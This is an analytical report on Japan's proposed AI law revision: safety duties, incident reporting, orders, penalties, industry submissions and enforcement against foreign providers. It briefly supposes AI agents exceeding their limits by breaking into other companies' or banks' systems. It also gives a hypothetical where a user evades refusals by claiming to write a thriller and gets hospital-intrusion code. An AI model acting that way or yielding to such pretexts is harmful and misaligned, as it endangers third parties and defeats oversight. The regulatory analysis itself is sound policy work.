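### The duty to take safety measures

This duty would apply to a provider as long as it offered a covered service, even if nothing had gone wrong. According to Kyodo, companies would have to make their AI refuse questions that might aid terrorism, such as how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They would also have to prevent their AI from overstepping its limits, for example by unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers. Faisal adds that providers of AI with offensive cyber abilities would have to verify their users and refuse requests that amount to cyberattacks.

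Verifying users matters because a question's wording often does not reveal its purpose. A hospital's security engineer and an extortionist may both ask how to exploit the same flaw in a server. Refusing both would leave the hospital worse defended, but it would be dangerous to help both. A provider that knows who its customers are can give the engineer more help than it would give an anonymous user.

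Refusing harmful requests does not stop an AI agent from breaking into a server while it carries out a harmless one. The provider would need other precautions, such as limiting which systems the agent can reach, monitoring it and being able to stop it. The Cabinet Office would therefore have to judge two quite different sets of safeguards under the same duty.

The group's draft describes a duty to take measures, which is more lenient than a duty to achieve a result. Determined users can often find ways around a model's refusals, so a law that demanded perfect refusal would put every provider in breach. Under the draft's duty, one successful workaround would be evidence of weakness but would not by itself prove a breach. The government would have to decide whether the provider had done enough, and it has not published a standard for deciding that.

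A provider would be in breach of the law as soon as its safeguards fell short, but it could be punished only if it then disobeyed an order. Even without such an order, a victim who sued for damages could cite the breach of statutory duty as evidence that the provider had been careless.

None of the accounts of the outline mentions a licence or government approval before a model's release. A company would decide for itself whether to launch, and the government would normally assess the safeguards afterwards.

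### Reports and inspections

Companies would have to report serious incidents without waiting for a request. The draft of 18 November refers to reports on the occurrence of serious harm, which suggests that a near miss would not count. If an AI agent broke into a bank's payment system and stopped payments, the provider would have to report it. The provider might not have to report the incident if it shut the agent down just before any damage occurred, even though officials could learn almost as much from it.

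The reporting deadline will matter as much as the definition. Under the rules on personal data leaks, a company must send a first report within about three to five days of learning of the leak and a full one normally within 30 days. Those time limits would be too long for an attack in progress. But a provider may learn only from the police or the press that somebody used its model in an attack, so the deadline would have to run from the day the provider found out.

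It is unclear whether the state could punish a company for hiding an incident without first demanding information from it. The draft's penalty for breaching the reporting duty is broad enough to allow this, but the explanation of indirect penalties refers only to demands from the authorities, and a company that hides an incident has not yet received one. The personal data law requires an order before a company can be punished for failing to report a leak.

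Requiring an order first would work poorly here. Officials cannot order a company to report an incident they have never heard of, and once they have heard of it, the company has less left to hide. A direct penalty for deliberate concealment would give the company a reason to come forward. It would punish only the concealment and leave the way the company developed its AI to the slower procedure, so the bill could include it without giving up the group's main principle.

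The power to collect reports would cover much of what an incident report missed. The working group also had possible harm in mind, so officials could demand answers about a near miss or a credible warning if the bill used equally broad wording and covered the company.

The group also recognised that developing high-performance models involves many trade secrets. 日本時事新聞 reported that the group would consider ways of protecting sensitive information and wanted to avoid duplicating procedures under other laws. Such protection would make a refusal harder to justify. A company that feared a leak could ask officials to restrict who saw its answer, but it would still have to answer the demand.

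Only Faisal's article reports that authorities could conduct on-site inspections if they found a company's safeguards lacking. The group's list of 18 November did not include inspections, and neither Jiji nor Kyodo mentions them. If the report is right, authorities would have to find safeguards lacking before they could inspect, but inspections are most useful for finding that out. The bill would therefore need to allow inspections on reasonable suspicion.

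Inspectors acting under Japanese regulatory laws can usually question staff and examine records. They cannot force entry if the company refuses, but the refusal is an offence. A similar provision in the AI bill would make obstructing an inspection punishable without a prior order, though nobody has reported such a provision so far.

### From recommendation to order

A recommendation would give the company a chance to fix its safeguards or explain why they were already adequate. The company could legally decline it, but it would have more weight than guidance under Article 16 because it would rest on a specific legal duty and an order could follow.

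The order would be the first binding instruction. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority normally has to let a company state its case before issuing such an order, and has to give reasons for it. The company can then ask a court to cancel the order, but unless the court suspended it, the company would have to obey while the case was pending or risk a penalty.

These protections take time. In 2022 Japan's data regulator went from a recommendation to an order against a website that published the details of bankrupt people, and in January 2023 it filed a criminal complaint because the operator had not obeyed. A delay of several months would be tolerable if a provider had kept poor records of its safety tests, but far too long if its model was helping someone attack a power grid.

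At the working group's first meeting, a member raised the idea of emergency orders. The personal data law allows the regulator to skip the recommendation in urgent cases, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets authorities skip the company's hearing when the public interest requires urgent action. The accounts of the outline do not mention an emergency order for AI. Leaving it out would be a serious weakness, because the government justifies the law largely by the need to act quickly.

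They also do not explain how far an order could go. An order to repair a filter and an order to withdraw a model from Japan could both concern safety measures, but they would affect the company and its customers very differently. A hospital or factory that relied on the model might suffer more from a sudden withdrawal than from the fault that prompted it. The bill should state whether the government can suspend a service and, if so, under what conditions.

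### Naming and AISI's assessments

Faisal reported that the government could publish the names of companies that failed to comply with recommendations or orders. If the Diet agreed, publishing them would have the clear legal basis that the current Act lacks. It would also give companies a reason to follow a recommendation even though ignoring one would not be a crime.

Publicly naming a company that had refused to repair a weakness in its model's defences could help criminals by showing them which model to try. The government could leave out the technical details or delay the notice until the company had fixed the problem, but a delay would reduce the pressure on the company to fix it.

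Expanding AISI's role would support the other powers. According to Faisal, AISI would carry out technical assessments of how well an AI performs and whether its safeguards are adequate. The results could influence whether a provider fell under the law and whether it received a recommendation.

None of the accounts describes AISI as having the power to issue orders or impose penalties, or mentions a penalty for refusing its tests. If a provider denied AISI access to a model, the government might still demand the company's own test results through report collection, or order it to arrange an assessment if the bill allowed that. A company could challenge an order in court by showing that the AISI test behind it was flawed, so AISI's work would need to be good enough to withstand such a challenge.

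### What would remain voluntary

The LDP's subcommittee had wanted to attach penalties to Article 16. The working group would instead create new powers over a small group of providers and attach the penalties to those powers. No account of the November drafts mentions a penalty for ignoring guidance or advice, so a company that ignored either under Article 16 would still go unpunished.

Article 16 would still be the main basis on which the government could approach the many companies outside the new rules. A provider within the rules would have to check which power a government letter was sent under, because it could decline a request for information under Article 16 but would probably commit an offence by refusing a demand for the same information through report collection. Officials would have to make the legal basis clear, since a company cannot fairly be blamed for treating an ambiguous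 letter as a request.

A covered provider would also have less to gain by refusing a voluntary request, because it would know that officials could follow up with a compulsory demand. Officials may well prefer to start with a voluntary request for that reason.

### How large the penalties might be

Faisal reported that businesses that disobeyed orders could be fined up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and that individuals could face up to a year in prison. Faisal's article is the only source for these figures, since Jiji and Kyodo give none and the draft of 18 November specified neither the type of penalty nor a maximum.

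The reported penalties match those the Diet introduced into the personal data law in 2020, which makes the report plausible but does not confirm it. Japanese drafters tend to keep penalties for similar offences consistent. Under the personal data law, a company that disobeys an order can be fined up to 100 million yen, and the person responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year.

A prison term would make this criminal law, so the Cabinet Office could not fine a company by itself. It would have to refer the case to the police or prosecutors, and a court would decide. The threat of prison would apply to individuals, such as a manager who chose to disobey an order. The headline of Faisal's article, about prison time for AI firms that "break the rules", is too broad, since according to the article itself the government would have to issue an order first.

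The penalty for withholding or falsifying a report could be much smaller. After the 2020 amendment to the personal data law, the maximum fine for either was 500,000 yen, compared with 100 million yen for a company that disobeyed an order. Faisal gives no separate amount for false reports on AI. If the drafters copied the personal data law here too, a large company might risk the small fine and stay silent until ordered to answer.

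According to 日本時事新聞, the working group's papers for 11 November listed higher penalties abroad, with a maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros in the EU and civil penalties of up to $1 million under the laws of California and other American states. The European Commission can also fine a provider for a breach without first issuing an order.

### Two companies under the proposed rules

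Suppose a developer in Nagoya offers a capable AI assistant that three million people in Japan use. AISI finds that anyone who claims to be writing a thriller can get working code for breaking into a hospital's network. The company has probably breached its duty to take safety measures. The government recommends that it fix the problem within 30 days. The company does so in two weeks, and the case ends without a penalty.

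The state would still have nothing to punish under the AI law if a criminal had already used the code to shut down a hospital, as long as the company reported the incident properly and answered every question, because it would have obeyed every instruction. The hospital could sue for damages, and the police could pursue the attacker. If next year's model had a similar weakness, the government would apparently have to start again with a recommendation, since nothing reported so far would let it penalize a company immediately for repeating a mistake.

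Suppose a developer in Fukuoka has excellent safeguards. After an attack on several water utilities, the government formally demands that every large provider report whether the attackers used its service. The Fukuoka company's records show that the attackers tried and that its model refused to help. Its managers conclude that they have done nothing wrong and do not report by the deadline.

This company would probably commit an offence by not answering, even though its product had worked as intended. If the final bill punished companies only for disobeying orders, the government would first have to order it to reply. In either case, its good safeguards would be no defence. The report might have contained account details or payment records that officials could have used to find the attackers before they tried another provider.

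Fining the careful company in Fukuoka but not the careless one in Nagoya is easier to defend as prevention than as fairness. The government can get the Nagoya company's faulty product repaired without punishing anyone, but it has no quick way to obtain the Fukuoka company's records without the threat of a fine. The Nagoya case still shows the plan's main weakness, which is that a company would face no penalty under the law for harm that occurred before officials noticed its poor safeguards.

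### When the rules could take effect

Kyodo reported on 11 November that the government planned to publish its overall reform plan by the end of the year. After the outline of 27 November, the government aimed to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. Faisal gives the target as the 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in January.

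The 2025 Act took three months from cabinet approval to final passage. A bill with criminal penalties may take longer, because the Diet would have to examine what counts as an offence as well as the government's aims. After the bill passed, companies would normally get time to prepare, and the government might have to settle technical details, such as the performance threshold, in separate regulations.

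Japan's Constitution bars punishment for acts that were lawful when committed, so the government could not use the new law to punish the companies for having refused to cooperate with the Article 16 investigation. Once the law was in force, however, the government could demand the same information again from any of those companies that the law covered.

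## What companies asked for, and whether penalties would reach foreign firms

Six AI companies gave evidence to the working group on 11 November 2026, the day its secretariat proposed binding duties. Three were Japanese: the telecoms group NTT, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that builds Japanese language models. The others were Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to 日本時事新聞, the Cabinet Office asked them how they saw the risks of AI, what they were doing about safety, and which hard or soft law they thought Japan needed.

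The Cabinet Office published the answers from Anthropic, Google, SB Intuitions and NTT but marked those from Sakana AI and OpenAI as not public. 日本時事新聞 summarised the first three but could not extract the text of NTT's file. OpenAI's unpublished answer is the most awkward gap, because the outline of 27 November was apparently written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

### Three positions

Anthropic went furthest in supporting regulation. It told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" and favored clear rules, with government oversight, that would apply only to developers of the most advanced models. The duties it considered suitable to make binding included reporting serious incidents and publishing or filing a risk report every six months. It also wanted one model evaluation and one report to be valid in every country.

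The case for this is that voluntary safety work puts a careful company at a disadvantage. If one developer spends three months testing a model and its rival spends three days, the rival reaches customers first. A binding rule would make both do the testing, and limiting it to the most advanced developers would spare companies whose models could not cause a catastrophe. A single report would also let safety staff spend time testing instead of rewriting the same findings for each government.

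Anthropic has a commercial interest here too, because a duty to write reports would add little work for a company that already writes them. That is a reason to look closely at which reports would count, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Anthropic suggested that Japan accept reports made under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Developers write those reports about themselves, and no authority checks them against the company's records. They would help officials understand a company's general approach to safety but would be of little use immediately after an attack on a Japanese power company.

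Anthropic was warier of regulation in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) quoted its view that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because methods for evaluating AI become outdated within months. It has since proposed that governments be able to block dangerous models and impose fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The two positions are partly compatible, since a law can require reports and punish defiance without fixing a technical standard. But the penalty Anthropic has proposed elsewhere is on a different scale from the one Japan reportedly plans.

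Google advised the working group against a "rigid approach" to frontier AI and asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before offering a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to be limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan.

Its argument about timing is a good one. Developers release and update models often, and a two-month check could leave Japanese hospitals and banks using an older model with known weaknesses while their counterparts abroad used the new one. A required test can also become worthless before the government replaces it. According to the Cabinet Office, a witness at a hearing before the 2025 Act said that publishing the results of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would mean little because companies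 had no common method or data for it. AISI's work may have reduced this problem, but two companies can still run very different tests and both report success.

Google's proposal on incidents is harder to accept. The working group wants information when serious harm may occur as well as when it has occurred. If companies reported only actual damage in Japan, officials might not learn about an AI agent that had shut down a port in Korea and was running on the same service in Yokohama. Google is right that a duty to report every suspicious event would make the useful reports hard to find, but a better definition of a serious near miss would address that without excluding near misses altogether.

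SB Intuitions asked that reports contain only what the government needs for its purpose, and that companies not face an excessive burden in handing over trade secrets. It also asked that the rules work the same way wherever a provider or its servers are located. Otherwise, it said, the burden would fall on the companies that take precautions in Japan.

This is a fair complaint from a company that competes with American and Chinese models for Japanese customers. If it has to delay a product to improve its safeguards while a foreign rival ignores the law without consequence, customers may move to the less careful service. The law would then have hurt a domestic developer and made Japan slightly less safe. SoftBank, the parent company, made a similar request in the 2025 consultation, so the two submissions represent the view of one corporate group. SoftBank is also a major investor in OpenAI,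 so the group has an interest on both sides of the question.

Google shared the concern about equal treatment and wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of size, home country or whether it publishes its model's weights. That would close a gap that favours downloadable models, but it conflicts with the working group's wish to spare smaller and less capable services.

### What the draft outline took up

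The working group circulated its draft outline on 18 November, a week after the hearing. Many of its qualifications match what the companies had asked for.

| Request | Company | Draft outline of 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation and one report valid in every country | Anthropic | Seeks consistency with foreign rules, without promising to accept foreign reports |
| A risk report every six months | Anthropic | Not among the listed duties |
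| Incident reports limited mainly to actual serious damage in Japan | Google | Requires reports of serious harm and would also let the state demand reports |
| No duties before release | Google | Lists a duty to take safety measures, without saying when it would begin |
| No duplication of other reporting systems | Google | Accepted as an aim |
| Care with trade secrets | SB Intuitions | Would consider how to protect sensitive information |
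| The same rules for foreign services | SB Intuitions, Google | Foreign services "naturally" covered if people in Japan use them to a certain extent |

The match does not prove that the companies changed the group's mind. Some members had raised the problem of foreign providers on 28 October, before any company appeared, and the secretariat had drafted the main duties before the hearing. The companies may have influenced how much paperwork the duties would involve, but there is no sign that they weakened the duties themselves. The power to demand reports became more explicit after the hearing.

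Several of the concessions are also only promises to consider something. Consistency with foreign law could mean that a company may submit its California report in Japan, or only that the Japanese form will have similar questions. A large developer could accept either. SB Intuitions may have no California report to reuse, in which case the first option would not save it from writing a report from scratch.

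The draft left the performance threshold, the size of the penalties and the extent of AISI's new role to be decided later. It also said that the law should cover foreign services, but did not explain how the government would make their providers comply. Kyodo had described this as an unsolved problem on 11 November, saying that the government would need a practical way to protect users in Japan if the law covered American AI companies.

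### Why a foreign company can be hard to punish

Japan can pass a law that applies to any service people in Japan use, wherever the provider is based, but the law would be harder to enforce abroad. Japanese officials cannot inspect an office in San Francisco, or even formally serve a binding order there, without the consent of the United States. They can send a company a written request, but they can already do that under the 2025 Act.

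The planned penalties would also be hard to enforce in the United States because they would apparently be criminal. American courts do not collect criminal fines for other countries. The extradition treaty between Japan and the United States covers only offences that carry more than a year in prison, and Faisal reported a maximum of one year for the AI offences. A manager in California who never travels to Japan could therefore ignore the threat of prison, although many executives of global companies would not want to accept that restriction.

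A foreign company with money in Japan is easier to penalize. If a Japanese court convicted it, the state could seize its bank accounts there or payments owed by its Japanese customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have operations in Tokyo, so they would find it hard to ignore Japanese law. But a Japanese subsidiary is a separate company, and its staff may sell access to a model without being able to change it or see its logs. An order to such a subsidiary would have no effect unless it could pass the order to the people who run the model.

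Foreign law may also prevent companies from answering. China's data security law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, so a Chinese developer could say that Beijing had not allowed it to answer. American law generally bars communication service providers from giving a foreign government the contents of users' messages unless the two countries have a legal agreement. It is less strict about account records, so OpenAI might be able to tell officials when a suspicious account was active more quickly than it could disclose what the user had written.

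These obstacles explain the warning at the working group's first meeting that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would burden mainly domestic firms. Inspectors can visit a developer in Nagoya unannounced, but they would need a Hangzhou developer's agreement to visit.

The size of this burden depends on the performance threshold. If no Japanese model meets it, the new safety duties will burden no Japanese developer, however poorly the government enforces them abroad. The objection becomes serious if the threshold is low enough to include companies such as SB Intuitions or Sakana AI. A high threshold would protect them, but then almost every company covered by the law would be hard for Japan to punish.

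### How Japan has dealt with foreign companies before

Japan had the same problem with foreign internet services until April 2021, because the communications ministry could not in practice apply the telecommunications law to a foreign provider with no equipment in Japan. An amendment then required foreign providers that serve people in Japan to register with or notify the ministry and to name a representative or agent in the country. The minister can also publish the names of companies that break the law.

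The representative gives officials an address in Tokyo where they can deliver a demand, so they know when the deadline starts and the company cannot easily claim that nobody received the order. None of the published accounts of the AI outline mentions a duty to appoint a representative, and the bill would be much weaker without one.

Company law provides the best example of Japan getting foreign firms to comply. A foreign company that does business continuously in Japan has to register and appoint a representative there, but for years many internet companies did neither. In March 2022 the justice and communications ministries asked 48 foreign companies to comply. The justice ministry then asked a court to consider penalties against several that had not, and Google and Meta registered that summer. The maximum penalty was 1 million yen, or about $6,300 at the exchange rate used in Faisal's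 report.

The prospect of losing $6,300 can't have worried Google. The companies had more to fear from a court finding that they were openly breaking Japanese law, and registration was cheap and did not require them to redesign a product or give up a customer. The case shows that Japan can get a large foreign company to do something inexpensive, which is encouraging for a duty to report. It is much weaker evidence that the company would take a profitable model off the market.

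Until 2022, the regulator under Japan's personal data law could advise a foreign company or recommend a change but could not order it to do anything. An amendment gave the regulator power, backed by penalties, to demand reports from foreign businesses and issue orders to them if they handle the data of people in Japan in connection with offering those people goods or services. If a company disobeys an order, the regulator can publish that fact.

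The law also lets the regulator serve documents abroad through a Japanese consulate or by asking the foreign government to deliver them. If the foreign government sends no proof of delivery within six months, the regulator can post a public notice, which takes effect six weeks later. Even a valid order could therefore take more than seven months to bind a company that is hard to reach. That delay may be tolerable for a badly written privacy policy, but the working group wants information within hours or days of a cyberattack.

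In June 2023 Japan's data regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data for training without consent and to explain in Japanese how it used people's data. It did not issue an order. Italy's data regulator had been much tougher two months earlier, ordering OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. Four weeks later OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

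The Italian order worked quickly on OpenAI, which Japan had only warned. The order was backed by fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, so it does not show that an order works without a serious penalty. But OpenAI made the changes before Italy had fined it. By then it had lost a month of Italian users, and it may also have worried that other European regulators would follow.

Japan has also tried publicly naming foreign companies. In March 2018 its financial regulator issued a public warning to Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, for serving people in Japan without registering, and it repeated the warning in June 2021. Binance bought a registered Japanese exchange in 2022 but did not move its Japanese customers off its global service until the end of 2023. Publicity alone was not enough, since Binance kept serving people in Japan through that service for more than five years after the first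 warning. The prospect of running a legal business in Japan probably did more to change its behaviour.

The regulator later found a quicker method when Apple, at its request, removed the apps of five unregistered exchanges from its Japanese store in February 2025. The exchanges had no presence in Japan that officials could easily control, but Apple, which distributed their apps, did. An AI provider also depends on other companies to reach its customers, who may use its model through an app store, an American cloud service with data centres near Tokyo, or a Japanese company that has built the model into its own product.

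This approach has limits. Someone who already has an app can often keep using it, and anyone can open a website in a browser. Japan would also find it difficult to order internet companies to block an AI service, because its Constitution protects the secrecy of communications. The government faced this problem in 2018, when it encouraged internet providers to block three sites that offered pirated manga or anime. Lawyers objected, and a plan to legislate for blocking collapsed.

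The experience suggests that Japan can bind foreign companies that want to stay in the country. It has had much less success with those that are content to serve Japanese customers from abroad. OpenAI and Google clearly want to stay, but a small provider that sells uncensored models over the internet probably doesn't, and it could be more dangerous than either of them.

### How large the fine would be

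The reported Japanese maximum penalty of 100 million yen, or about $628,000, is the same as the maximum in the Diet's 2024 law on large online platforms. That law covers Google, Meta, TikTok and X, so lawmakers have already considered the amount suitable for foreign companies of this size.

The table shows what the maximum penalties would mean for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, which is about $27 million a day, or $1.14 million an hour.

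| Law | Maximum penalty | Amount for this company | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, as reported | 100 million yen | About $628,000 | 0.006% | 33 minutes |
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| European Union | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | $300 million | 3% | 11 days |

For this company, the European maximum is almost 480 times the Japanese one. The 15 million euro figure would not apply, because it exceeds 3% of turnover only when turnover is below 500 million euros. California's penalty is close to Japan's, but it applies to each violation, so a company that broke several rules could pay several million dollars.

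The Japanese fine looks like an even weaker incentive for safety than its size suggests because, unlike the European and Californian penalties, it would apply only after a company had disobeyed an order.

The Japanese fine, however, only has to make defying an order more expensive than obeying it, which is easier than making bad safety unprofitable. Whether the fine is large enough depends on what the order requires.

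Suppose the $10 billion company earns 3% of its revenue, or $300 million a year, in Japan, and the government orders it to hand over the records of a suspicious account. The work takes two engineers and a lawyer a week and costs perhaps $30,000. A fine of $628,000 is more than twenty times that, so even a company that cared only about money would comply if it expected to be caught and fined. If the maximum fine for withholding a report turned out to be 500,000 yen (about $3,100), as it was in the personal data law after 2020, the same company would save money by not complying.

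Suppose the government orders the company to withdraw its model from Japan for a month while it repairs a dangerous fault. The company would lose about $25 million in revenue, about forty times the maximum fine. If it considered only the fine, it would pay and keep selling. The government could issue another order and prosecute again, but the company's revenue from Japanese customers would cover the fine in less than a day.

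A fixed maximum is much harder on small companies. For a Japanese developer with $50 million in annual revenue, 100 million yen would be about 1.3% of that revenue, 200 times the share that the larger company would pay. Courts could reduce the fine for a small company but could not exceed the maximum for a large one. So even if Japan solved every problem of serving papers abroad, the fine would still be a stronger deterrent for SB Intuitions' smaller competitors than for Google.

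Japan could tie the fine to sales, as it has done in competition law. Its law on smartphone software allows the Fair Trade Commission to charge Apple or Google 20% of the relevant sales in Japan for certain violations. The Commission imposes this charge itself, without a criminal trial. In December 2025, the day before the main rules took effect, Apple announced that iPhone users in Japan would be able to install apps from other stores. A charge on sales suits violations that earn money better than it suits a refusal to answer a letter, but a fine set as a percentage of Japanese revenue would at least be larger for companies that earn more in Japan.

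### What might matter more than the fine

The order would probably influence OpenAI, Anthropic or Google more than the financial penalty. Lawyers for large companies normally advise them to comply with a binding order from the government of a major market or challenge it in court, so the companies do not usually decide order by order whether to obey. Defying an order could breach their contracts with customers, worry their insurers and prompt closer scrutiny from other governments. Declining advice under Article 16 has none of these effects.

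Foreign regulators could also use a Japanese order as evidence. If the government found that a model helped users attack hospitals and the developer refused to fix it, officials in Brussels would want to know why the same model was safe enough for Europe. The European Union could then impose a large fine, which Japan could not do. This would work best if the order explained the fault in enough detail for others to check, which depends on AISI having the staff to do that.

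Losing access to the Japanese market would be the strongest threat to a company that earns a lot there. In the example above, one day without Japanese customers would cost the company about $820,000, more than the reported maximum fine. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court suspended the social network X after it failed to name a legal representative in the country. X then appointed one, blocked accounts as the court had ordered, and paid more than $5 million in fines. Service resumed about five weeks after the suspension.

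Japan would be reluctant to suspend a model outright. If thousands of its companies depended on the model, they would be hurt at once, and the government has spent the past year urging them to use more AI. The United States could also turn a ban on an American model into a trade dispute. A narrower order would be more credible because the government would be more willing to carry it out. Officials could suspend new sign-ups, or only the function that had caused the danger.

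The government could also put pressure on a provider through its purchasing, which would hurt the public less. Ministries could refuse to buy from a provider that had disobeyed an order, and banks and power companies might do the same. The government would not need to find the provider's assets or persuade a foreign court to help. It would need to apply the same rule to Japanese companies. The Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials to punish a provider for declining voluntary guidance, so the government would also have to make sure they did not.

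None of these methods would have much effect on a provider that has no Japanese office, no large customers and no reputation to lose. When Italy's data regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, and the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. People could still download DeepSeek's published models from other websites, and a Japanese order would face the same problem. For such models, the government would have to rely on the Japanese companies that host them and on better defences at the hospitals and power companies that an attacker might target.
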